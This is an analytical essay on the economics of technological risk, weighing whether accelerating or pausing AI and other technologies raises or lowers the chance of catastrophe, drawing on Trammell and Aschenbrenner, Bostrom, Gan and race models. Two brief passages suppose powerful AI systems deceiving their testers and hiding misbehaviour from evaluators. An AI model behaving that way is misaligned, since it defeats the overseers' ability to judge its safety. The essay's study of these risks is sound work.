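Thorstad's doubts don't by themselves support slowing down. If β is no greater than α, catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero. The speed of progress doesn't affect whether catastrophe eventually comes, but it may have a large effect on when. A civilisation that stopped at a hazard rate of 0.01 per cent a year could expect to last 10,000 years, while one that went on to a permanent rate of 0.2 per cent could expect to last 500. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when γ is below 1. In their slides, they add that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology.

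Even if further progress eventually leads to safety, someone might reasonably not want to go through the danger that comes first. A participant in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, an online discussion, imagines that risk is low today but will peak at a very high level. Stagnation might then be better. Suppose that today's hazard rate is 0.01 per cent a year and that reaching safety carries a cumulative hazard of 1.5. Continuing gives humanity a 22 per cent chance of a very long future. Stopping gives it a 90 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years, and its chance of survival falls to 22 per cent only after 15,000 years. If today's hazard rate is instead 0.1 per cent, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure, the chance falls to 22 per cent after 1,500 years.

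Whether to go through the dangerous period depends on values as well as facts. Anyone who gives enormous weight to the distant future should want to get through it. Someone who mainly wants the next thirty generations to live in peace might prefer to halt technological progress, if that were possible.

### Safety that improves on its own calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner provide the most damaging counterexample themselves. Suppose that safety improves with the passing of time, whatever happens to technology. Trust between governments might be like this, or the experience that engineers gain from running the same machines for years. In the counterexample, the hazard rate is

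*h* = *A* / (1 + *t*)²

so technology makes the world more dangerous, while the calendar makes it safer. Technology grows as *A* = (1 + *t*)ᵏ. When *k* is below 1, cumulative risk is finite and equals 1/(1 − *k*). With *k* at one half, for example, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent.

Suppose that technology speeds up and *k* becomes 1.5. The hazard rate still falls towards zero, but much more slowly. When *t* reaches 99, the hazard rate is 0.1 in the faster world and 0.001 in the slower one. The total hazard over time grows without limit in the faster world, so acceleration cuts the chance of survival from 14 per cent to zero.

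The earlier result fails in this model because acceleration doesn't speed up everything that affects the hazard rate. In the simpler model, all of those factors speed up together, so a world that advances faster also becomes safe sooner. In this model, a faster world reaches dangerous technologies sooner but has to wait just as long for safety. Real acceleration probably falls somewhere in between. Money can speed up vaccine research, but it is much harder to speed up the years of inspections and kept promises that make a treaty credible.

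Clancy's philanthropist, whose grants speed up science but not defensive AI, is in a similar position. Suppose a period with a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year would otherwise begin in twenty years and end in sixty. If faster science starts it five years earlier without changing when it ends, the chance of surviving it falls by about one percentage point. Clancy weighs such losses against gains in health and income.

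Safety can also improve while a dangerous technology stands still, because people can use the time to work on safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models AI development in which safety research can continue during a pause, and the resulting knowledge makes every later system less dangerous. A pause in one technology therefore differs from the stagnation that Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn about, in which nothing improves.

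Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about speeding up or slowing down every determinant of the hazard rate together, and they say explicitly that it has no implications for speeding up or slowing down only some technologies. Faster, please! takes the paper to suggest that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all, but AI is only one technology, even if an important one. Delaying it might still be a mistake, for instance if it would have provided a defence that nothing else could, but that needs a separate argument about what AI would do.

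### Rivals are not one planner

In the policy model, one planner balances consumption against safety for the whole world. The world has never had such a planner, and it is hard to see how one could exist while states race each other. Carl Shulman, who writes on existential risk, raised this problem in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft. He thought a world that had solved its conflicts and understood the risks could easily combine high consumption with very low risk, but in a world that hadn't, fear of conquest could drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people became.

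This objection is serious because it concerns the mechanism that makes the hazard rate fall. The planner gives up consumption for safety, and consumption matters less as society grows richer. A state that gives up a weapon may also give up protection against its rival, and there is no reason to expect that protection to matter less as the state grows richer. A wealthy country may even feel it has more to lose from defeat. Growth would then pay for larger arsenals as well as better safeguards, and the hazard rate might not fall at all.

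Trammell and Aschenbrenner have two replies. The first is that the simpler model has no planner, so acceleration still cannot make catastrophe more likely in it, whatever determines the hazard rate at each level of technology. This is true, but the simpler model does not explain why safety should ever arrive, which was the point of adding policy. The second is that policy need not be perfect today. Slowing down would reduce cumulative risk only if a policy failure were "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of reaching careful, wealthy societies sooner.

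That is a demanding standard for critics, but rivalry could plausibly meet it. States have always feared one another, and growing richer has not stopped them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments spend far too little on existential risk, even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. But people three hundred years ago apparently made no effort to prevent a man-made existential catastrophe, whereas Toby Ord estimated that direct spending had reached about $100 million a year by 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the true effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work aimed at smaller disasters. Willingness to pay has clearly risen, but we can't tell from this whether it is rising faster than the danger.

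The economists Growiec and Prettner also say the rise-and-fall curve depends on certain conditions. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth and extinction risk from transformative AI, they expect people to shift resources to safety as they notice the danger, unless something such as a lack of coordination stops them. They add that the shift may never happen if AI systems' values become fixed before anyone realises that growing consumption raises the risk.

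*The Economics of p(doom)* also considers milder assumptions about how danger grows. In one version, the hazard rate rises only with the logarithm of consumption, and in another it never exceeds a fixed ceiling. With steady growth and no spending on safety, the hazard rate keeps rising in the first version and stays well above zero in the second, so cumulative risk is infinite in both. The paper concludes that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety, and that present efforts are too small.

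Also, if the greatest danger is only a decade or two away, the effect of wealth on safety will mostly come too late. One reader in the 2019 discussion asked why Aschenbrenner's graphs covered hundreds of years, when most discussion of AI risk concerned the next 20 to 100. At 2 per cent growth, the world becomes about 22 per cent richer in ten years. That might change attitudes to safety a little, but it would hardly make careless governments careful. AI might itself make growth much faster, but then the danger would arrive at the same time as the wealth.

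### The safest speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since stated their conclusion differently. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they say the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes a passage that shows why this rate can have an upper limit. Faster growth reduces state risk, but it can increase transition risk if running many dangerous experiments at once is worse than running them one after another. The safest growth rate is then finite, but still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

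Trammell and Aschenbrenner disagree with Jones most clearly about whether halting progress is safe. In Jones's models, all the danger comes from introducing new technologies, so stopping is perfectly safe. With γ above 1, a planner advances technology to a certain level and then halts, and the speed of the advance has no effect on cumulative risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that the world already has nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies, so halting would leave people living with those forever. This objection seems right as an argument against permanent stagnation.

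A race can be slower without stagnating. If technology is now advancing faster than the safest speed, slowing down somewhat would reduce the risk, and if it is advancing more slowly, speeding up would. To tell which is the case, we would need to know how much of the danger comes from living with existing technologies, how much comes from introducing new ones, and how sharply the danger from new ones increases when people hurry.

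## Whether more time means better preparation

The case for slowing down rests mainly on transition risk, the danger that comes with introducing a technology. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares this risk to crossing a minefield. The speed of the crossing does not in itself change the danger, so going slowly helps only if the person crossing uses the extra time to look for mines.

### When the pace matters

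Trammell and Aschenbrenner give two examples of transition risk: a laboratory at the frontier of virology, and an AI system whose effects are unknown but immediate. To cover such cases, they let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress, *s*, as well as the level of technology, *A*. Leaving out safety spending, it is

*h* = *k* × *A*ᵅ × *s*ᶻ

where *k* and α are constants. The exponent *z* measures how strongly the danger responds to the pace. If *z* is 1, doubling the pace of experiments doubles the danger per year, and if *z* is 2, it quadruples it. Adding up the risk by level of technology instead of by year gives

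*X* = ∫ *k* × *A*ᵅ × *s*ᶻ⁻¹ d*A*

When *z* is 1, each experiment carries a fixed risk regardless of its date, so speed does not affect cumulative risk. Going slower reduces cumulative risk when *z* is above 1 and increases it when *z* is below 1.

Suppose researchers will run 100 dangerous experiments over ten years, at a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year. The chance of survival is 90 per cent. At half the pace, the experiments take twenty years. If *z* is 1, the hazard rate halves and the chance of survival is still 90 per cent. If *z* is 2, the hazard rate falls to a quarter and the chance of survival rises to 95 per cent. If *z* is one half, the hazard rate falls only to about 0.7 per cent and the chance of survival drops to 87 per cent.

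For some technologies, *z* is plausibly above 1. If two laboratories run risky experiments in the same month, neither can learn from the other's mistakes, and the few specialists who can check such work have less time for each experiment.

Safety spending weakens this argument. When the pace of experiments rises, a planner who already spends on safety has a reason to spend more, and some spending protects against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses, for example, costs about the same whether one laboratory is operating or ten. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once such spending has begun, a brief slowdown reduces risk only if *z* is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the β and γ from their simulation. Before the planner starts spending on safety, which in the simulation is more than twenty years away, the threshold is 1. They say that their formula exaggerates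 the benefit of shared protection, since each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. They also say that the model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

### How long to wait

Suppose that a dangerous technology would end the state risk if people introduced it safely. Let *T* be the number of years they wait, *d* the state risk per year, and *p*(*T*) the probability that the introduction goes fatally wrong after that wait. The chance of surviving both the wait and the introduction is

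exp(−*dT*) × (1 − *p*(*T*))

Another year of waiting adds state risk, *d*, but a disaster in that year changes the outcome only if the introduction would have gone well. The added risk therefore lowers the chance of a good outcome by about *d* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the introduction goes badly. Another year improves the odds only if it reduces *p* by more than that amount.

If *d* is 0.2 per cent and *p* is 20 per cent, a year's delay must cut *p* by more than 0.16 percentage points. If *d* is 1 per cent, it must cut *p* by more than 0.8 points. Neither standard is very demanding. Suppose *p* starts at 20 per cent and safety research cuts it by a tenth of its current value each year. With *d* at 0.2 per cent, the best wait is about 22 years. By then *p* is just under 2 per cent, and the chance of survival has risen from 80 to 94 per cent. With *d* at 1 per cent, the best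 wait is about 8 years, and the chance of survival rises only to 84 per cent.

The same rule counts against waiting when *p* isn't falling. If research has stalled with *p* at 90 per cent and will never resume, delay only adds to the danger for someone who cares only about long-term survival. The case for waiting also depends on which dangers *d* includes. If AI would do nothing to prevent nuclear war, the risk of nuclear war is no reason to hurry AI.

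Binder (2021) used a model of this kind in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, and that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always make the world safer. Making a dangerous system somewhat less dangerous could persuade such people to launch it sooner.

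### What makes the danger fall

Some safety research has to happen in sequence. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however many doctors work on it. If research on a dangerous technology is like this, more funding can't substitute for more time. The case for delay is weaker if many researchers can work in parallel, because a government could then get much of the same benefit by hiring more of them.

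Trial and error also takes time, because people must build, use and repair weaker versions of the technology before they move on to the dangerous ones. Trial and error works only if the weaker versions fail in the same ways as the stronger ones. Studying an AI system that is too weak to attempt deception can't teach testers how a powerful one might deceive them.

For this reason, a delay may help much more at some times than at others. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) separates the time before developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the time between building it and fully deploying it. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Until it exists, researchers can study only its precursors, but afterwards they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it in their work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress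 in safety once AGI exists, followed by diminishing returns.

In Bostrom's illustrative figures, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for one year, then 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and 2 per cent a year after that. At these rates, the first sixteen months would remove almost half of the risk, while the next five years, at the 5 per cent rate, would remove less than a quarter of what was left. These numbers are assumptions, but the reasoning behind them is plausible. However, waiting so late could be dangerous. Bostrom thinks systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the chance of a major war, so the state risk might be unusually high during the months when safety research is most productive.

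Institutions also learn slowly, because even when a government writes a rule quickly, it finds out where the rule fails only by enforcing it. The treaty that requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections took effect in 1970, twenty-five years after Hiroshima. Inspectors had to develop their methods, and governments had to see that inspections could work.

### What can cancel the gain

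Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, made an early case for delay in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She thought people who feared advanced AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down. She argued that researchers could help slow it without a worldwide ban, for instance by choosing other work or persuading colleagues to do so. She also questioned whether anyone had to race to build AI, since winning would be worthless if the winner's system killed everyone. A common reply is that more time would be valuable in principle, but the world would not benefit much from it.

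One reason more time may not mean better preparation is overhang, the build-up of unused inputs during a delay. Bostrom describes a pause in AI development during which hardware and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ends, developers can use all these improvements at once, and nobody has learned from the intermediate systems that would otherwise have been built. If the computing power available to a developer doubled every year, the first system after a five-year pause could use 32 times as much as the last system before it.

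The assumption that implies a slow pace is safer also implies that such a jump is more dangerous. If *z* is 2, taking five steps in a single year carries five times the total risk of taking one step a year for five years. A pause followed by a jump could therefore be worse than no pause, unless people made enough progress on safety during the pause.

The size of the overhang depends on the rules of the pause. A pause that also limits chip production leaves fewer chips to accumulate, and limits on the size of each new system could prevent a jump in capability after the pause ends. It is harder to stop people from thinking of better algorithms. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until people can build dangerous systems on consumer hardware, and then nobody can govern them.

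A careful developer who waits may also let a careless one go first. Suppose the careful developer's system would carry a 10 per cent risk if launched today and 8 per cent if launched next year, while the careless rival's would carry 30 per cent. Waiting would then increase the overall risk if it gave the rival more than about a 9 per cent chance of launching first.

This is partly why the kind of pause matters. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to spend some of its lead time on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks any lead is now only a few months long. A government moratorium could last longer, though it might exempt the military or send the work abroad. An international prohibition with strict inspections would close those gaps, but it might also become permanent or require a dangerously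 powerful enforcer. He thinks a more limited agreement might be possible, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

Finally, people may simply waste the time. If *p* stays at 20 per cent through a ten-year delay with *d* at 0.2 per cent, the delay lowers the chance of survival by about 1.6 percentage points. Bostrom worries that companies could spend a pause on paperwork that does not reduce the dangers. If the pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help. They might also keep postponing a launch. He allows that a campaign for a pause could do some good even if it failed, for example by bringing more money to safety research.

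### Counting the people alive now

The break-even rule is based only on whether humanity survives. Bostrom considers what would be best for people who are already alive, and usually finds that they should wait much less time. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, many people who die during a delay would have lived without it. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will kill the patient if untreated.

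His basic model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, which means a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. After a successful launch, everyone's chance of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone immediately. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy when

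(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *p* is below about 97 per cent. This depends heavily on the promise of very long lives. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

When people can wait for the technology to become safer, the rule is nearly the same as before, but each person's own chance of dying replaces the state risk. With *p* at 20 per cent, another year is worthwhile only if it cuts *p* by more than about 1.9 percentage points, twelve times the 0.16 points needed when only the species counts. If *p* starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8 months, after which people would launch superintelligence with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. The best wait is 22 years when only the species counts.

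The table gives the best waits for other cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

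Long waits make sense mainly when the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly but still enough to be useful. If safety improves quickly, a short wait achieves most of the gain, and if it improves very slowly, the gain is usually not worth the deaths that occur during the wait.

When Bostrom values each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best wait grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. When he also assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good, the best wait falls to zero. He says that such changes don't overturn the basic result, which is true in many cases but not all. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, the discount alone changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. The exact figures are therefore a weak guide for anyone who expects slow progress on a serious danger.

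When the model includes a burst of safety progress once AGI is reached, the best plan is often to get there quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI would normally arrive in ten years, and the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year until it arrives. Someone who could choose any date would get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

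If tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, it is better to let the results decide the launch date than to fix it in advance. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, doing so lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a system fails.

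People alive today would also disagree about the launch date. By the same formula, with *p* at 20 per cent, someone with ten years left should want to wait another year only if the delay cut *p* by more than about 7.9 percentage points, while for someone with sixty years left, 1.3 points would be enough. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

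### Objections to the shorter wait

In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does favour an earlier launch in many of his scenarios, but he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, since nobody fully controls the launch date and attempts to change it have other effects. He also sets aside the interests of future generations, and notes that he argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be best for them if the delays reduce existential risk.

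In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that besides healthy years for themselves, people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but pointed out that concern for relatives can also favor an earlier launch, since people may want one for the sake of their elderly parents.

Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, each would have had reason to gamble humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality, and humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago. Someone else pointed out that a launch could go wrong without killing everyone. A few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death.

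Bostrom replied that he considers the interests of existing people only one part of a more plausible ethical view. He also thought that governments act more as if they were serving their present citizens than as if they counted all possible future people equally. This may describe governments accurately, but it doesn't answer Kulveit. In the example above, people who would give up some of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely should want to wait between 8 months and 22 years.

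Better medicine could bring the two answers closer together. One participant suggested cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or treatments for ageing would lengthen the best wait for people now alive. In one of his scenarios with a starting risk of 50 per cent, cutting ordinary mortality to the level he expects after superintelligence lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

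## Whether the order of inventions matters more than their speed

Delaying a dangerous technology helps if a protective one catches up, but speeding up the protective one could have the same effect. Bostrom's differential technological development calls for both. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to expand research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. The order of two dangerous technologies can also matter. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early partly because it could help people build defences against self-replicating machines, whereas advanced nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

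*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a principle for governments, companies and philanthropists. It contrasts risk-increasing technologies with several kinds that can make them less harmful. A safety technology modifies the dangerous one, as carbon capture modifies a coal-fired power station. A defensive technology limits the harm without changing the dangerous one, as a vaccine does. A low-risk substitute offers similar benefits, as solar panels do when they replace the power station. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) renamed the principle but kept these categories.

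### Two inventions in either order

Suppose biologists will develop two technologies in the next 20 years. One is a tool that lets a small group design a deadly virus, and the other is a platform that can quickly produce a vaccine against any new virus. One arrives after 10 years and the other after 20, so the pace of progress is the same whichever comes first. If the tool comes first, the world is exposed to it for 10 years without the vaccine platform, but if the platform comes first, it is already available when the tool arrives.

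Suppose also that the tool brings a 1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe until the platform exists, and none afterwards.

| Order and speed | Tool arrives | Platform arrives | Years exposed | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool first | year 10 | year 20 | 10 | 9.5% |
| Tool first, double speed | year 5 | year 10 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Tool first, half speed | year 20 | year 40 | 20 | 18.1% |
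| Platform first | year 20 | year 10 | 0 | 0% |

Doubling the speed of both technologies halves the exposure, but inventing the platform before the tool removes it. If the tool comes first, progress would have to be ten times as fast to bring the risk just below 1 per cent.

Delaying the tool to year 20 or bringing the platform forward to year 10 would close the gap, so nobody would need to carry out the whole swap. But if the vaccines removed only half of the danger, bringing the platform forward would cut the risk between years 10 and 20 from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent, while delaying the tool would remove it. From year 20 onwards, the annual risk would be 0.5 per cent in either order, and catastrophe would eventually be certain unless someone found a better defence.

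Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for faster progress, but they also think that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. The example favors their suggestion, however, because it assumes that people can change the order of inventions, that they know which technology is protective, and that work on vaccines does not also help people design viruses.

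### Can anyone change the order?

Anders Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, argues that the order of inventions is often an accident. Many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, and some remain possible for a long time before anyone builds them. His example in *Differential Technology Development* is vaccines, which could have come before long sea voyages. Chinese doctors were inoculating people against smallpox by 1549. If Europeans had had vaccines before they crossed the Atlantic, the epidemics that followed in the Americas might have been less severe.

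Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that governments and investors have already changed the order in which energy technologies developed. For a long time, renewable power could not compete with coal and oil, but people who worried about the climate paid for it anyway, and subsidies kept the industry going until it could.

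Solar power is good evidence that money can bring a protective technology forward. Sandberg reports that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. After ten doublings, which multiply the total by about a thousand, a module would cost about 11 per cent of its original price. A subsidy that makes people buy panels earlier therefore makes panels cheap earlier.

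The example of solar subsidies is weaker evidence about weapons. Electricity from a solar panel runs the same fridge as electricity from coal, so buyers lose little by switching. A government that wants a bomb to deter its enemies can't buy a harmless substitute that deters them equally well. Solar power also became cheap long after people had begun burning coal on a large scale. The subsidies therefore shortened an existing period of harm, which is useful against a slowly growing danger but not against one that could kill everyone at once.

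Drago also mentions the American Moon landing programme. Sandberg thinks that this and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, each brought a technology forward by at least a decade. But both came out of military rivalry and took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. They show that a determined government can put one technology ahead of others, even one as dangerous as the atomic bomb.

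Speeding up a protective technology has an advantage over delaying a dangerous one because it needs less agreement. Suppose that ten laboratories could each build the virus-design tool, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that this is safe. If they decide independently, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will build it. Sandberg and others call this the unilateralist's curse. The same arithmetic helps protective work. If ten funders could each pay for the vaccine platform, and each independently has only a 20 per cent chance of doing so, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will.

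### Shields that depend on arrows

Drago's claim that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields is true of some defences, but others depend on the technology they are meant to control.

Permissive action links are electronic locks that stop people from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States used atomic bombs in 1945 but began installing the locks only in the 1960s, after President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in NATO countries. Engineers could hardly have perfected the locks before the bomb existed, but they could have started much sooner, and much of the later delay had little to do with engineering. Sandberg says that the armed forces resented the locks and were slow to adopt them. According to one account, which the Air Force disputes, officers set the codes for some missiles to a string of zeros. A protective technology therefore has to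 be in use, not merely invented, before the danger arrives. Sandberg advises building security in from the start, because safety features added late often do little.

Reconnaissance satellites depended on dangerous technology in a different way. In the 1950s the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal to let each country photograph the other from the air, and neither could easily check how many missiles the other had. American satellites began returning photographs in 1960, and within about a year they helped show that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans feared. When the two countries agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, they relied on satellites and other monitoring from outside each other's territory to check compliance without inspectors on the ground, and they promised not to interfere with that monitoring.

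Earlier spy satellites might have made earlier arms limits possible. But the rocket that carried the first successful American spy satellites was a modified ballistic missile, so more money for launching satellites would also have helped missile designers. The photographs were also useful for choosing targets. Satellites could count missile silos, but they could not see how many warheads each missile carried.

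The same dependence complicates Sandberg's other imagined history, in which people develop space rockets before nuclear weapons. He suggests that humanity might then have had settlements beyond Earth that could survive a nuclear war. This is possible, but long-range rockets would also have been ready to carry the first atomic bombs. From the beginning, governments would have had perhaps half an hour's warning of an attack, instead of the hours they had when bombers were the only way to deliver the bombs. It isn't clear that this order would have been safer.

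### Knowing which technologies protect

To change the order deliberately, people have to recognise dangerous technologies before they spread. In 1980 David Collingridge described why this is difficult, in what is known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses, habits and laws have grown up around the technology, and it is hard to change.

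Experts make serious mistakes about what a technology is for. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that reflect little radar. According to Sandberg, officials told Ufimtsev that the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design stealth aircraft. Biologists can also get results they didn't expect. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who wanted to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally made one that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones.

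A technology's dangers are easier to predict when they follow from its defining feature. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a chemical one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that societies have managed risks better when they understood how the harm would come about, even if the technology was new.

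Work on quantum-resistant encryption shows that a defence can be developed before the danger exists. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. Nobody has built one that can do this, but in 2024 the American standards agency NIST published its first encryption standards designed to resist such an attack. This was possible because the problem was precise and mathematicians could work on it without building a quantum computer. But the new encryption has to be in use well before such a computer exists, since a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them later.

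It also helps if a technology spreads slowly. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a harmful technology that can become safe as people develop vaccines, laws or other remedies, though this is harder once the technology operates on a large scale. Limiting its scale gives people time to learn about the harm and reduce it. This only partly answers Collingridge, because someone still has to impose the limit before the harm is obvious.

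Protective technologies can be hard to identify too. A system that shoots down missiles seems purely defensive, but a government that has one may be more willing to strike first, because it can hope to stop a weakened retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted such systems by treaty in 1972, partly for this reason. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an online essay, considers technologies that would work only for genuine defence. Bostrom recommended developing surveillance vigorously because it would help governments enforce bans on dangerous technologies, but it would also help a repressive world regime stay in power, which he counts as an existential catastrophe.

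### Paying for protection without feeding the danger

Research on protection often produces knowledge useful for attack. Suppose grants bring the vaccine platform forward by five years, from year 20 to year 15, but shared techniques also bring the virus-design tool forward by one year, from year 10 to year 9. The period of exposure falls from ten years to six, so the grants are worthwhile. If the same grants brought the tool forward by six years, to year 4, the exposure would rise to eleven years. Funding protective work therefore narrows the gap only if it speeds up the protective technology by more years than the dangerous one. The standard is stricter if the vaccines are imperfect, because an earlier tool also adds years of the danger that they can't stop.

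Von Neumann doubted that anyone could keep the two apart for long, but Clancy points out that even a few years could be valuable. In the example, a few years would be enough if the vaccine platform arrived in that time.

How much protective work also advances dangerous technology depends on the project. Better protective masks barely help someone designing a virus, while research on how viruses evade vaccines could help a lot. In AI, the overlap can be large. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* warns that AI could help people design new pathogens, but also notes that it can help scientists create vaccines, tests and treatments for them on demand. It proposes designing and funding biosecurity alongside the biotechnology, because biosecurity has consistently lagged behind. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how much computing power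 developers should devote to AI safety, including cases where extra safety research also makes AI more capable.

Protective work may not be profitable even when it is clearly useful. A vaccine platform prevents harm to millions of people who never buy anything from its maker, and before a pandemic it may have few customers. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) regards this as part of the wider problem of aligning the values and institutions of a liberal society, including the market, with differential technological development.

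### Defensive acceleration

The best-known programme of this kind comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as clean indoor air, vaccines and secure software. He called this d/acc, and others call it def/acc or defensive acceleration. Buterin also prefers defences that people can use without a central authority to decide who is dangerous, so he would be wary of Bostrom's enthusiasm for surveillance. In a follow-up in January 2025, he also suggested that if milder rules were not enough, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical time.

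*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that defensive acceleration could be enough in a world with light regulation and widely available AI. The defences would have to block every weapon of mass destruction, since threats of retaliation would not work there. That would be hard to achieve. If there were five separate ways to cause a catastrophe, and each had a 90 per cent chance of having an adequate defence, the chance that all five did would be only 59 per cent. This is a strong argument against relying on defence alone, but not against funding it, and the paper accepts that faster defensive work might avoid some risks.

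AI could also change the order of inventions without anyone planning it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) is about tracking how far AI systems are taking over AI research. Such automation could speed up both dangerous capabilities and safety work, but perhaps not equally. Researchers can usually tell whether a system has become more capable, but they have more trouble telling whether it has become safer, especially if it hides its misbehaviour. Governments and courts may not speed up at all. If so, speeding up research in general would put dangerous capabilities further ahead, and safety work would need extra support to keep pace.

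Gan's model suggests how much the relative pace of safety research could matter. Gan compares rules for AI development that each use up one year of a developer's lead. Under one assumption about what drives progress in safety, a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 68 percentage points if safety research continues, but by only 17 if it stops as well. Under a less favourable assumption, the figures are 49 and 12. The numbers depend on the model and nobody should treat them as forecasts, but in both cases about three-quarters of the benefit comes from letting safety research continue. Anyone negotiating a one-year pause should therefore care a great deal about what research it allows.

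## How rivalry raises the risks that competitors accept

The danger of a technological race depends on how much risk the competitors will accept to win, as well as on how fast they are going. Suppose a dangerous technology could arrive in 2040 in either of two ways. A single laboratory with no close rival might spend its last year on tests, or two evenly matched laboratories might each skip the tests because they expect the other to skip them. The date is the same in both cases, but the launch is more dangerous in the second.

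### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race to build the first powerful AI, though they think the model also fits other races with a large prize for finishing first. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone. A team can therefore win through greater capability or by skimping on safety, and the larger µ is, the more capability matters relative to skimping.

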